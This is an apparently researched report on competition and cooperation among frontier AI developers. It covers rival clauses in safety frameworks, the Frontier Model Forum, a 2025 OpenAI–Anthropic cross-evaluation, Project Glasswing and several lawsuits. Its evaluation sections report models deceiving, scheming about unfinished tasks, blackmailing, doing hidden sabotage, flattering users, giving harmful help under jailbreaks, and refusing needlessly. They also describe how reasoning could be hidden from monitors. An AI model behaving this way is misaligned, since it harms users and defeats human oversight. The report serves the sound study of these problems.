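Anthropic has kept the right to continue developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable one, but it has not promised to do so. In April 2026, it added that it may consider pausing even when the appendix doesn't require it. The Indian Express overstated the change when it reported that Anthropic would not stop development after such a release.

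Here, a model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times, so a doubled year would bring growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

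On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the decision was based on "what we expect from future models" and the company's rate of progress, not on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

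The announcement probably brings Anthropic close to meeting half of the condition in the table's first row. The other half requires clear evidence that no other developer, including OpenAI and Google, will soon have such a model, which is hard to imagine while the companies are so closely matched. Anthropic could avoid the second row's requirement if even one relevant competitor kept its safety work secret. It can therefore reach one of the most worrying thresholds in its policy without having to delay, and it has not publicly indicated that it is applying either rule.

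### What the other developers wrote

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 and added a clause about rivals to the second version in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

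The Decoder reported that an internal group advises on safeguards, but OpenAI's management makes the final decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Management therefore judges whether a rival has been careless, even though it would gain most from finding carelessness.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. This condition is looser than OpenAI's, since Google DeepMind could decline to adopt a safeguard simply because a rival had not adopted it.

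Meta's framework, also from February 2025, depends on rivals' actions less explicitly. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its highest risk level, but a model reaches that level only if it would enable a catastrophic attack that existing tools would not. If a competitor has already released a model that enables the attack, Meta's model may never reach that level, and Meta could then continue developing it without declaring an exception.

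xAI's framework of August 2025 seems to have no clause about rivals. It relies on numerical limits, for example that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons.

| Company and version | What triggers a change | Who decides | What it must publish | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A clear lead or careful competitors add a duty to delay | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A comparison with competitors, if it helps to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high | None |
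| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Management, with board oversight | An acknowledgment of the adjustment | None |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar safeguards | Internal councils | No specific duty | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools already make the attack possible | Senior managers | No specific duty | None |
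| xAI, August 2025 | No explicit clause | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report explaining the risks.

The last column is more informative for OpenAI than for Google or Meta. OpenAI's own rules forbid it from lowering its safeguards under the clause without telling anyone, but Google and Meta could take a rival's conduct into account without outsiders noticing.

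### Two firms whose promises lapse together

Suppose two developers each promise to keep full safeguards for as long as the other does. Each quarter they earn the amounts in the haulage table. Each earns 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns 4 and its rival earns 0.

If one firm had promised to be careful no matter what, the other could skip its safeguards and earn 4 every quarter. A conditional promise takes that option away, because the careful firm stops being careful once it notices. Let k be the number of quarters this takes, and let δ be the value of next quarter's earnings relative to this quarter's. Cheating brings in 4 for k quarters and 1 from then on. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

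$$3 \geq 4(1-\delta^k)+\delta^k, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta^k \geq \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If δ is 0.9, both firms keep their promises as long as each would detect a breach by the other within ten quarters. If they think the race is nearly over and δ falls to 0.6, each would have to detect a breach within two. So conditional promises can hold both firms to the standard when each can see what the other is doing and both expect to be in business for a long time. The promises are weakest near the end of a race, when the stakes are probably highest.

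This calculation assumes that neither firm makes mistakes. Suppose instead that both are honest, but that in any quarter each has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has lapsed. It then drops its safeguards, the other sees this and does the same, and neither ever goes back. The chance that both are still careful after three years is

$$0.98^{2\times 12}\approx 0.62$$

If five developers each watch the other four, they make 20 judgments a quarter about whether a rival is still being careful. If one error is enough to release everyone, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are still being careful after three years is below 1%. This estimate is too pessimistic, because real companies would talk to each other before giving up and their errors would not be independent. But it shows why a promise that depends on what rivals do needs a high standard of proof.

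OpenAI's clause has some protection against such a collapse. Requiring confirmation makes false alarms rarer, and a public announcement gives the accused company a chance to show that it is still careful. The duty to stay more protective than the rival also limits how far safeguards can fall. Suppose both firms start with safeguards worth 80 out of 100 and one cuts its own to 40. The other may drop to 45, but it must stay above 40. If the first firm has the same clause, it can't use that drop to justify further cuts, because it is already less protective than its rival. The fall stops there, but both firms are now far below where they started, and the four conditions don't require a firm to restore its safeguards if its rival improves.

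OpenAI must keep its safeguards if it doesn't know what its rivals are doing, whereas Anthropic doesn't have to delay if it is similarly uncertain. Suppose four competitors are all careful, and each has an independent 80% chance of providing evidence strong enough to convince Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to match their caution in only 41% of cases (0.8⁴). Two firms that both used Anthropic's rule could keep each other careful once each had given the other convincing evidence of its caution, but both could also be careless indefinitely without breaking their commitments.

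### Whether a careful company should restrain itself alone

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the total risk from all developers' AI is what matters. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. By this argument, a unilateral pause could make the world less safe.

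The argument is good if the pause would be long and the rivals are careless. It is much less convincing if a company could finish its safeguards with a few weeks' delay and still stay near the front. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before the problem existed. Its old exception for careless rivals could have covered that situation if it arose.

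The opposing charge is that such clauses turn the weakest policy into the common one. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out OpenAI's clause about rivals as soon as it appeared. The charge is only slightly unfair to OpenAI, which has to keep its protections stronger than the rival's, because the clause covers any frontier developer. The least careful one could therefore determine how much protection the others need to offer.

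Critics of Anthropic complained more about trust. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. In a second post, he described the new text as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cited the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argued that if Anthropic, while in the lead, doesn't at least meet the rules it recommends for everyone, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed.

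In its policy, Anthropic makes recommendations for how the whole industry should keep catastrophic risk low, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its promises therefore fall short of what it says safety requires.

The new policy requires more of Anthropic in other respects. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and acknowledge when those risks are high in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. It also publishes safety goals and records whether it met them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met one on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, by completing an automated system for finding ways around its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program combined. A company can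 also hold back without having promised to, as Anthropic did when it paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Did the policies converge?

All five developers now have, at least in form, some kind of threshold with safeguards attached, which none of them had in August 2023. OpenAI followed Anthropic within three months and Google DeepMind within eight, so Anthropic's example may have influenced them. Meta and xAI waited until around the Seoul deadline.

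Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological weapons in May 2025, OpenAI did the same for its ChatGPT agent in July, and Google added safeguards in August when its Deep Think model came close to one of the company's own thresholds. The models were reaching similar capabilities, so the companies may have been responding to the same danger rather than to each other. But the timing fits poorly with the theory that developers weaken their policies to match the weakest one. xAI released Grok 4 in early July without a published safety report, and about a week later OpenAI tightened its safeguards instead of using its new clause on rivals' conduct.

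Other changes loosened safety requirements. OpenAI's second framework dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels and the category for dangers that nobody has yet identified. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected most to losing that category, because OpenAI would now revise its rules only after such a danger became known. He accepted that the two lower levels might look pointless when every decent model already reached "medium". Fortune reported that OpenAI also made tests of whether models could spread disinformation voluntary rather than mandatory. That September, Google instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

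By April 2025, three of the leading developers had also given themselves permission to relax their safeguards if a competitor did. Anthropic widened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, Google DeepMind made its own adoption of safeguards depend on other developers in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause that April. Nobody has shown that they copied each other, and each may have seen the same weakness in promising to be careful alone.

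Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The law doesn't set the thresholds or safeguards, so a company can still weaken its policy as long as it explains why.

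## 2016–2026: shared safety research and tests of one another's models

Frontier safety policies cover a company's own models, but since 2016 developers have also worked on safety across company lines, through joint papers, private warnings and, in 2025, tests of each other's models. Some of this work needs no cooperation, since a company can publish a safety method for everyone to use without speaking to a competitor. But when a company privately tells a competitor about a flaw, it has to trust the competitor not to leak or exploit the information.

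### Papers by researchers at competing companies

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was probably the first well-known safety paper by researchers at competing developers. Three of its six authors worked at Google, one at OpenAI and two at universities. They described five research problems, often using an imaginary cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't cover vases, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. The paper reviewed existing work and suggested experiments, so the companies gave away very little by publishing it.

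A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a new training method together. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down as a score. A person watches two short clips of the system's behavior and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a total reward, R. The probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B is then

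$$\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

If the predicted rewards total 2 for A and 1 for B, the reward model assigns a 73% probability to the person choosing A. If the person chooses B, training raises B's predicted reward relative to A's. Meanwhile, the main system learns to maximize the predicted reward. It needed human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, and it learned some complex new behaviors from about an hour of a person's time.

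OpenAI later used a version of this method to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT, so the joint safety paper helped create the product that set off the commercial race. Neither company gave up a market in 2017, because neither sold anything like ChatGPT, but the episode gives companies a reason to be more careful about sharing their next safety method.

There seems to be no published count of such papers, so it is hard to tell whether they became rarer after 2020. A simple count could also mislead, because safety research has grown so much that the number of joint papers could rise while their share falls. Researchers also change employers, so a paper with the same co-authors could count as joint work one year and in-house work the next. Jan Leike, for example, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2024.

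Researchers at competing developers continued to publish joint papers. In 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities. In 2024, a team that included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI showed how a paying customer could extract part of a commercial model, after warning the affected companies. In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defenses against attacks on language models and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

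The subject matter seems to have changed. The best-known recent papers recommend policies, attack defenses that are already public, or test models that anyone can pay to use. For example, participants in Anthropic's fellowship program worked with researchers at the startup Thinking Machines Lab on over 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles, and found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently. The research is useful, but it didn't require any of those companies to reveal how they train their models.

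Companies have also withheld research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategic. One employee said the company had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security flaws.

### A joint warning about written reasoning

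In July 2025, about 40 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and people from universities, nonprofits and the British government. Many recent models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI can read this text and may notice that a model is planning to deceive someone. On hard tasks the model may need to write its plan down, because it can do only a limited amount of computation between one word and the next.

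The researchers warned that developers could easily lose this advantage. If a company trains a model to produce reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to hide its plans. New designs might also reason in numbers that people can't read. The researchers asked developers to measure how well monitoring works, publish the results and consider them when training and releasing models.

After testing Anthropic's models that summer, OpenAI (2025) reported that its own model o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often avoided such language even while deceiving someone. A monitor that works well on one company's model may therefore miss the same behavior in another's.

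The researchers' employers risked almost nothing when the researchers signed the paper, but following its advice could put them at a serious disadvantage. A company might discover that its models become cheaper and more capable when they stop reasoning in words. If it kept the reasoning readable and its rivals didn't, it would fall behind. The paper made recommendations but did not commit any company to accept that loss.

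### What passes through the Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum in 2024, and the Forum's executive director named the same six members in testimony in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). xAI is the only one of the five main developers that isn't a member. In October 2023 the Forum announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research, financed by its founders and several philanthropists. The fund helps researchers who have no laboratory backing, but the sum is small for companies of this size.

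The Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange private information in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into or manipulate models, and information about who is behind them.
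- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary. Revealing that an unreleased model has a dangerous new capability carries much more competitive risk than warning a rival about a jailbreak, because it shows the rival how far ahead the company is and perhaps what to work on next. In the models of continuing races, secrecy about capabilities makes it harder for companies to hold back together, which suggests that this riskier information matters most.

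Little is known about what members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had shared the information covered by the agreement, and mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Most of these examples required little sacrifice from the companies that shared. The Forum didn't publish the number of warnings, name the senders or describe a case in which a warning changed a release. Outsiders can't tell, for instance, whether any member used the agreement to warn rivals that AI agents might break out of their tests.

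The full agreement isn't public either. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that this makes it impossible to know whether or how anyone would enforce it. But the comment also makes a good argument for private channels. Although private sharing helps a direct competitor, it carries less risk of bad publicity, so a company's lawyers and press officers may allow it for worrying results that they wouldn't let researchers publish.

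In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information, which suggests the 2025 agreement had not removed all the obstacles. The Forum also planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, so xAI would presumably be a candidate.

In November 2026 the Forum released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak gets zero to three points on each of these: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy to discover. Added capability matters most. A jailbreak that helps someone overload a website, for example, may score zero on added capability because criminals already sell that service.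 A common scale would let a company that receives a warning judge how urgent it is. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft before then.

### Sharing information about copied models

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a more capable one, which can be far cheaper than building an equally good model from scratch. Companies often distill their own models but object when competitors distill them without permission.

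The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. It also cites an unnamed person who said US officials estimate that American developers lose billions of dollars in profit a year to copying.

Sharing information makes sense because each company sees only part of the copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a business customer. Companies that compare suspicious accounts could find connections between them sooner.

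This sharing may improve safety, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But it also protects the companies' revenue. A cheap imitation of any of their models takes customers from all of them, so each gains from helping the others. The clearest example of sharing through the Forum is therefore weak evidence that its members would make sacrifices for safety.

### The cross-evaluation of 2025

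In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. Both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison.

Both companies used the public API, but each relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other. The results therefore describe the models' own behavior, and a product such as ChatGPT might have blocked some of the same answers.

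*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) relied most on an automated auditor. One Claude model played the user and invented scenarios from about 250 starting prompts, and another scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. OpenAI relied more on fixed tests. One contained 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions, and another put the models through 13 staged tasks 100 times each.

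| Test | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave harmful help; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Sycophancy | Anthropic | A problem to some degree for every model except o3 |
| Blackmail in invented scenarios | Anthropic | 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini, in a modified version of the test |
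| Hidden sabotage | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they handled the tools better |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | Claude models did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Factual questions without web search | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
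| Scheming | OpenAI | Lowest rates for o3 and Sonnet 4; almost no difference between the companies |

OpenAI's worst results were on misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making drugs and bombs and planning terrorist attacks. The tests used hidden instructions that encouraged the models to comply, after which a direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things, though it resisted more and often had to be given an elaborate excuse. In a separate experiment, Anthropic let an automated auditor look for weaknesses on its own, 50 times per model. OpenAI's models again did somewhat worse, but this time o3 was no better than the Claude models, so its good result on misuse depended partly on the test.

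Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user too much. In some long conversations, models first urged a simulated user who seemed delusional to get help, but began to encourage the delusions after the user ignored this advice. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. Even o3, which did best overall, went along with a simulated cancer patient's increasingly implausible story about a plot to poison them.

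On factual questions, the companies' reasoning models made different trade-offs. Take two imaginary models that are right half the time when they answer. Out of 100 questions, one answers 30 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while the other answers 90 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, their total values are

$$15(1-c) \quad\text{and}\quad 45(1-c)$$

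The model that answers more is better if c is below 1 and worse if c is above 1. OpenAI found something similar on one test, where o3 and both Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. So the high refusal rate is a flaw when someone wants help with a quiz but an advantage when they are checking a medical dose. These tests also barred the models from searching the web, and with web access they all did extremely well.

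The scheming test checked whether a model would misbehave under pressure and then lie about it, for example by claiming to have finished an impossible programming task. Because an average doesn't show how scheming is spread across tasks, OpenAI also counted the tasks in which a model never or rarely schemed. A model that schemes every time in one of the 13 tasks and never in the others averages 7.7%, the same as one that schemes 7.7% of the time in all of them.

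### How much the tests proved, and what they cost

Neither company wanted readers to treat the results as a precise ranking. The scenarios were artificial and deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. Each company also knew its own models better. Anthropic had OpenAI's models use tools through a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI's automatic grader misjudged every model in the jailbreak test, but Claude more often. After checking by hand, OpenAI thought grading errors caused most of the measured gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models.

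Other biases worked against each company's own models. OpenAI and its partner Apollo Research had developed most of the scheming tasks to trip up OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses. Both companies also published comparisons that were unflattering to their own models. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better, and OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following system instructions when a user tried to override them. That makes the reports more credible than companies' usual claims about competitors.

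Testing each other's models required more of OpenAI and Anthropic than a joint paper would have, but they limited the risk of embarrassment by exchanging results before publication. By the time the results were published, both companies were selling newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so most of the embarrassing results were about older ones. A customer could have run many of the tests without permission, though not with the filters relaxed. SQ Magazine noted that Anthropic had also restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over violations of Anthropic's terms of service.

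Neither company let the other test an unreleased model. Anthropic also couldn't run tests that require a model's private reasoning text, which employees of both companies had just described as a valuable way to catch misbehavior. Developers have a commercial reason to hide this text, because competitors can use it to train their own models.

The two companies disagreed about how easy the exercise was to repeat. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and thought common software would make the next round easier. Bowman and colleagues wrote that close coordination takes "substantial logistical investment" and expected it to be only a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought releasing tests publicly would reach more developers.

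Anthropic released SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing, and the materials for its blackmail scenarios. In October 2025 it added Petri, an automated auditor similar to the one it had used on OpenAI's models. That month, OpenAI released models that classify content according to rules the user writes. Meta had offered a safety classifier called Llama Guard since 2023.

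Open tools reach developers that would never sign an agreement with Anthropic, and they let universities check a company's claims. But a developer can train a model to pass a published test without making it safer in other situations. Companies also give away less by publishing than it might appear, because a test reveals how a company looks for problems but little about how it trains its best models.

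### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave some rivals access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model it had decided not to release to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, these rivals and other selected organizations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source software.

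The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, about ten times the initial size of the Forum's safety fund, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

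The partners included rivals of Anthropic. Google competes with it directly, and Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models. But Google and Amazon are also large shareholders in Anthropic. OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not among the named launch partners, and OpenAI ran its own program for vetted security specialists. The choice of partners is easy to defend on security grounds, since billions of people depend on software from Google, Microsoft and Apple, but some critics raised antitrust objections.

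Anthropic gave up an unclear amount of revenue by not selling its best model to everyone, so Glasswing cost it more than a shared warning would have. But the restriction also protected Anthropic from blame for attacks, and the project advertised the model to some of the world's largest software buyers. Partners could use the model but got neither its weights nor its training methods. Glasswing was a program for securing software, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would let Google examine an unreleased model for dangerous behavior and publish what it found.

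### The second testing deal

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to repeating their cross-evaluation in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. It would have let each company test the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and each would have promised not to keep the other's data.

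*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the talks as still going on in September. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The second article is weak evidence because it relied on a podcast's summary of other reporting, but no signed agreement seems to have followed.

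Ehsan suggests some reasons why companies might back out of testing one another's models. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak and could use that model's answers to train its own, a practice called distillation. A rival's written warning could also become evidence in court if the company releases the model anyway and it causes harm. Musk, who had suggested a similar idea, said that the liability in such a case "would be enormous". The risk of liability would make a warning harder to ignore, but it also gives a company a reason not to ask for one.

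These objections aren't decisive. Paying customers can already collect a commercial model's answers, and the promise not to keep data would have reduced the risk further. A company's own tests also leave written evidence. The 2025 exercise went ahead despite the same problems, but it was a pilot. Under a binding agreement, a company would have found it harder to stop after an embarrassing result.

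Developers have looked for other ways to work together since then. In September, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working with Google and Anthropic for several weeks. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan for a joint standards body without government oversight, which the companies hoped to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compared it to FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. If the new body had similar powers, it could set common tests and penalize members that fail them, which the Forum doesn't do.

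### Outsiders get more access than rivals

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give independent evaluators much more access than they had ever given each other. OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, they can see unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

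| Arrangement | Who gets access | Unreleased models | Internal material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-evaluation, 2025 | A rival | No | No |
| Proposed deal, 2026 | A rival | No | None reported |
| Project Glasswing, 2026 | Selected partners, including Google and Microsoft | Yes, for security work | No |
| OpenAI's evaluators, 2026 | Four independent organizations | Yes, for some | Yes, depending on the work |
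| Anthropic's evaluator, 2026 | METR | Yes | Most, but not model architecture, user data or legal material |

This makes sense commercially, because METR doesn't sell a competing model and has less use for trade secrets. It also weakens the case for cross-evaluation, since an independent evaluator can examine more and has no competitor to embarrass. But a rival's researchers train frontier models themselves, so they may recognize problems from their own work that an independent evaluator might miss. METR can partly make up for this now that it has access to both companies. If it finds that one company has solved a safety problem the other still has, it will need the first company's permission to share any confidential details.

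## 2018–2026: lawsuits, recruitment battles and public feuds

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing each other's models. At the same time, Meta was hiring OpenAI's researchers, Musk was suing OpenAI, and Anthropic was about to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Most of the developers' conflicts were about money, staff or customers, but the most serious one of 2026 began with a disagreement about safety.

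### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 after losing an argument about who would control the organization. In counterclaims filed seven years later, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he had demanded to run its planned for-profit arm, own most of the shares and control the board, at least at first. According to OpenAI, he said he needed most of the equity because a self-sustaining colony on Mars would cost $80 billion. The other founders refused and also rejected his proposal that Tesla absorb OpenAI. Musk says he stopped funding OpenAI because its leaders were deceiving him, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

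Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the case in June without explanation and sued again in August, according to Fortune (2025). By then he owned xAI, a direct competitor. He claimed that he had donated $38 million on the understanding that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit, and that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning it into a business. He demanded up to $134 billion and the removal of both men, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The money was to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI answered that his donations came with no conditions and that he was suing because he couldn't control the company.

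In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the main claims to trial. She thought the evidence about Musk's conditions was unclear but should be heard by a jury. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes a private note Brockman wrote in late 2017, two months after Musk had heard that Brockman wanted to keep the nonprofit structure. Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". OpenAI's commercial arm became a b-corp, or benefit corporation, in 2025. The note could show that Brockman knew Musk was relying on a false assurance, or that he was trying to avoid giving one.

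On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) explains that, under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose if they found that the time limit had passed. Musk had known about the for-profit company since March 2019, which probably hurt his case. By OpenAI's account, he turned down shares in it and asked Altman to tell people that he had no financial interest in it.

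Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. He is right that no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. But when a donor waits five years to object, investors and employees make commitments assuming he won't object.

Musk and xAI also claim that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding rivals. Gonzalez Rogers has doubted these claims because competition in AI is so fierce, but she asked for fuller arguments before deciding. In counterclaims that are also pending, OpenAI accuses Musk of harassment and of making a "sham bid" of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. The judge let these accusations proceed that August and dismissed two racketeering claims by Musk, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

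In July 2026 she appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate, and ordered both sides to send people with authority to settle, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. On 10 August Musk and xAI denied OpenAI's main accusations. Musk had not formally filed his appeal by then, according to Mondaq. A party normally can't appeal until the whole case is over, so he had asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he lost, but she hadn't granted it.

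### xAI's trade-secret suit

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that employees had taken confidential information, including source code, when they moved there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and had only pointed to eight employees who left at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI also hadn't alleged facts showing that they used stolen secrets in their new jobs, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) adds.

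xAI filed a new version in March that concentrated on one engineer, Xuechen Li. It alleged that OpenAI had encouraged him to discuss his work at xAI. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June and did not allow another. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) gives her reason, which was that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A month later xAI gave notice of an appeal. Hours after that, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reports.

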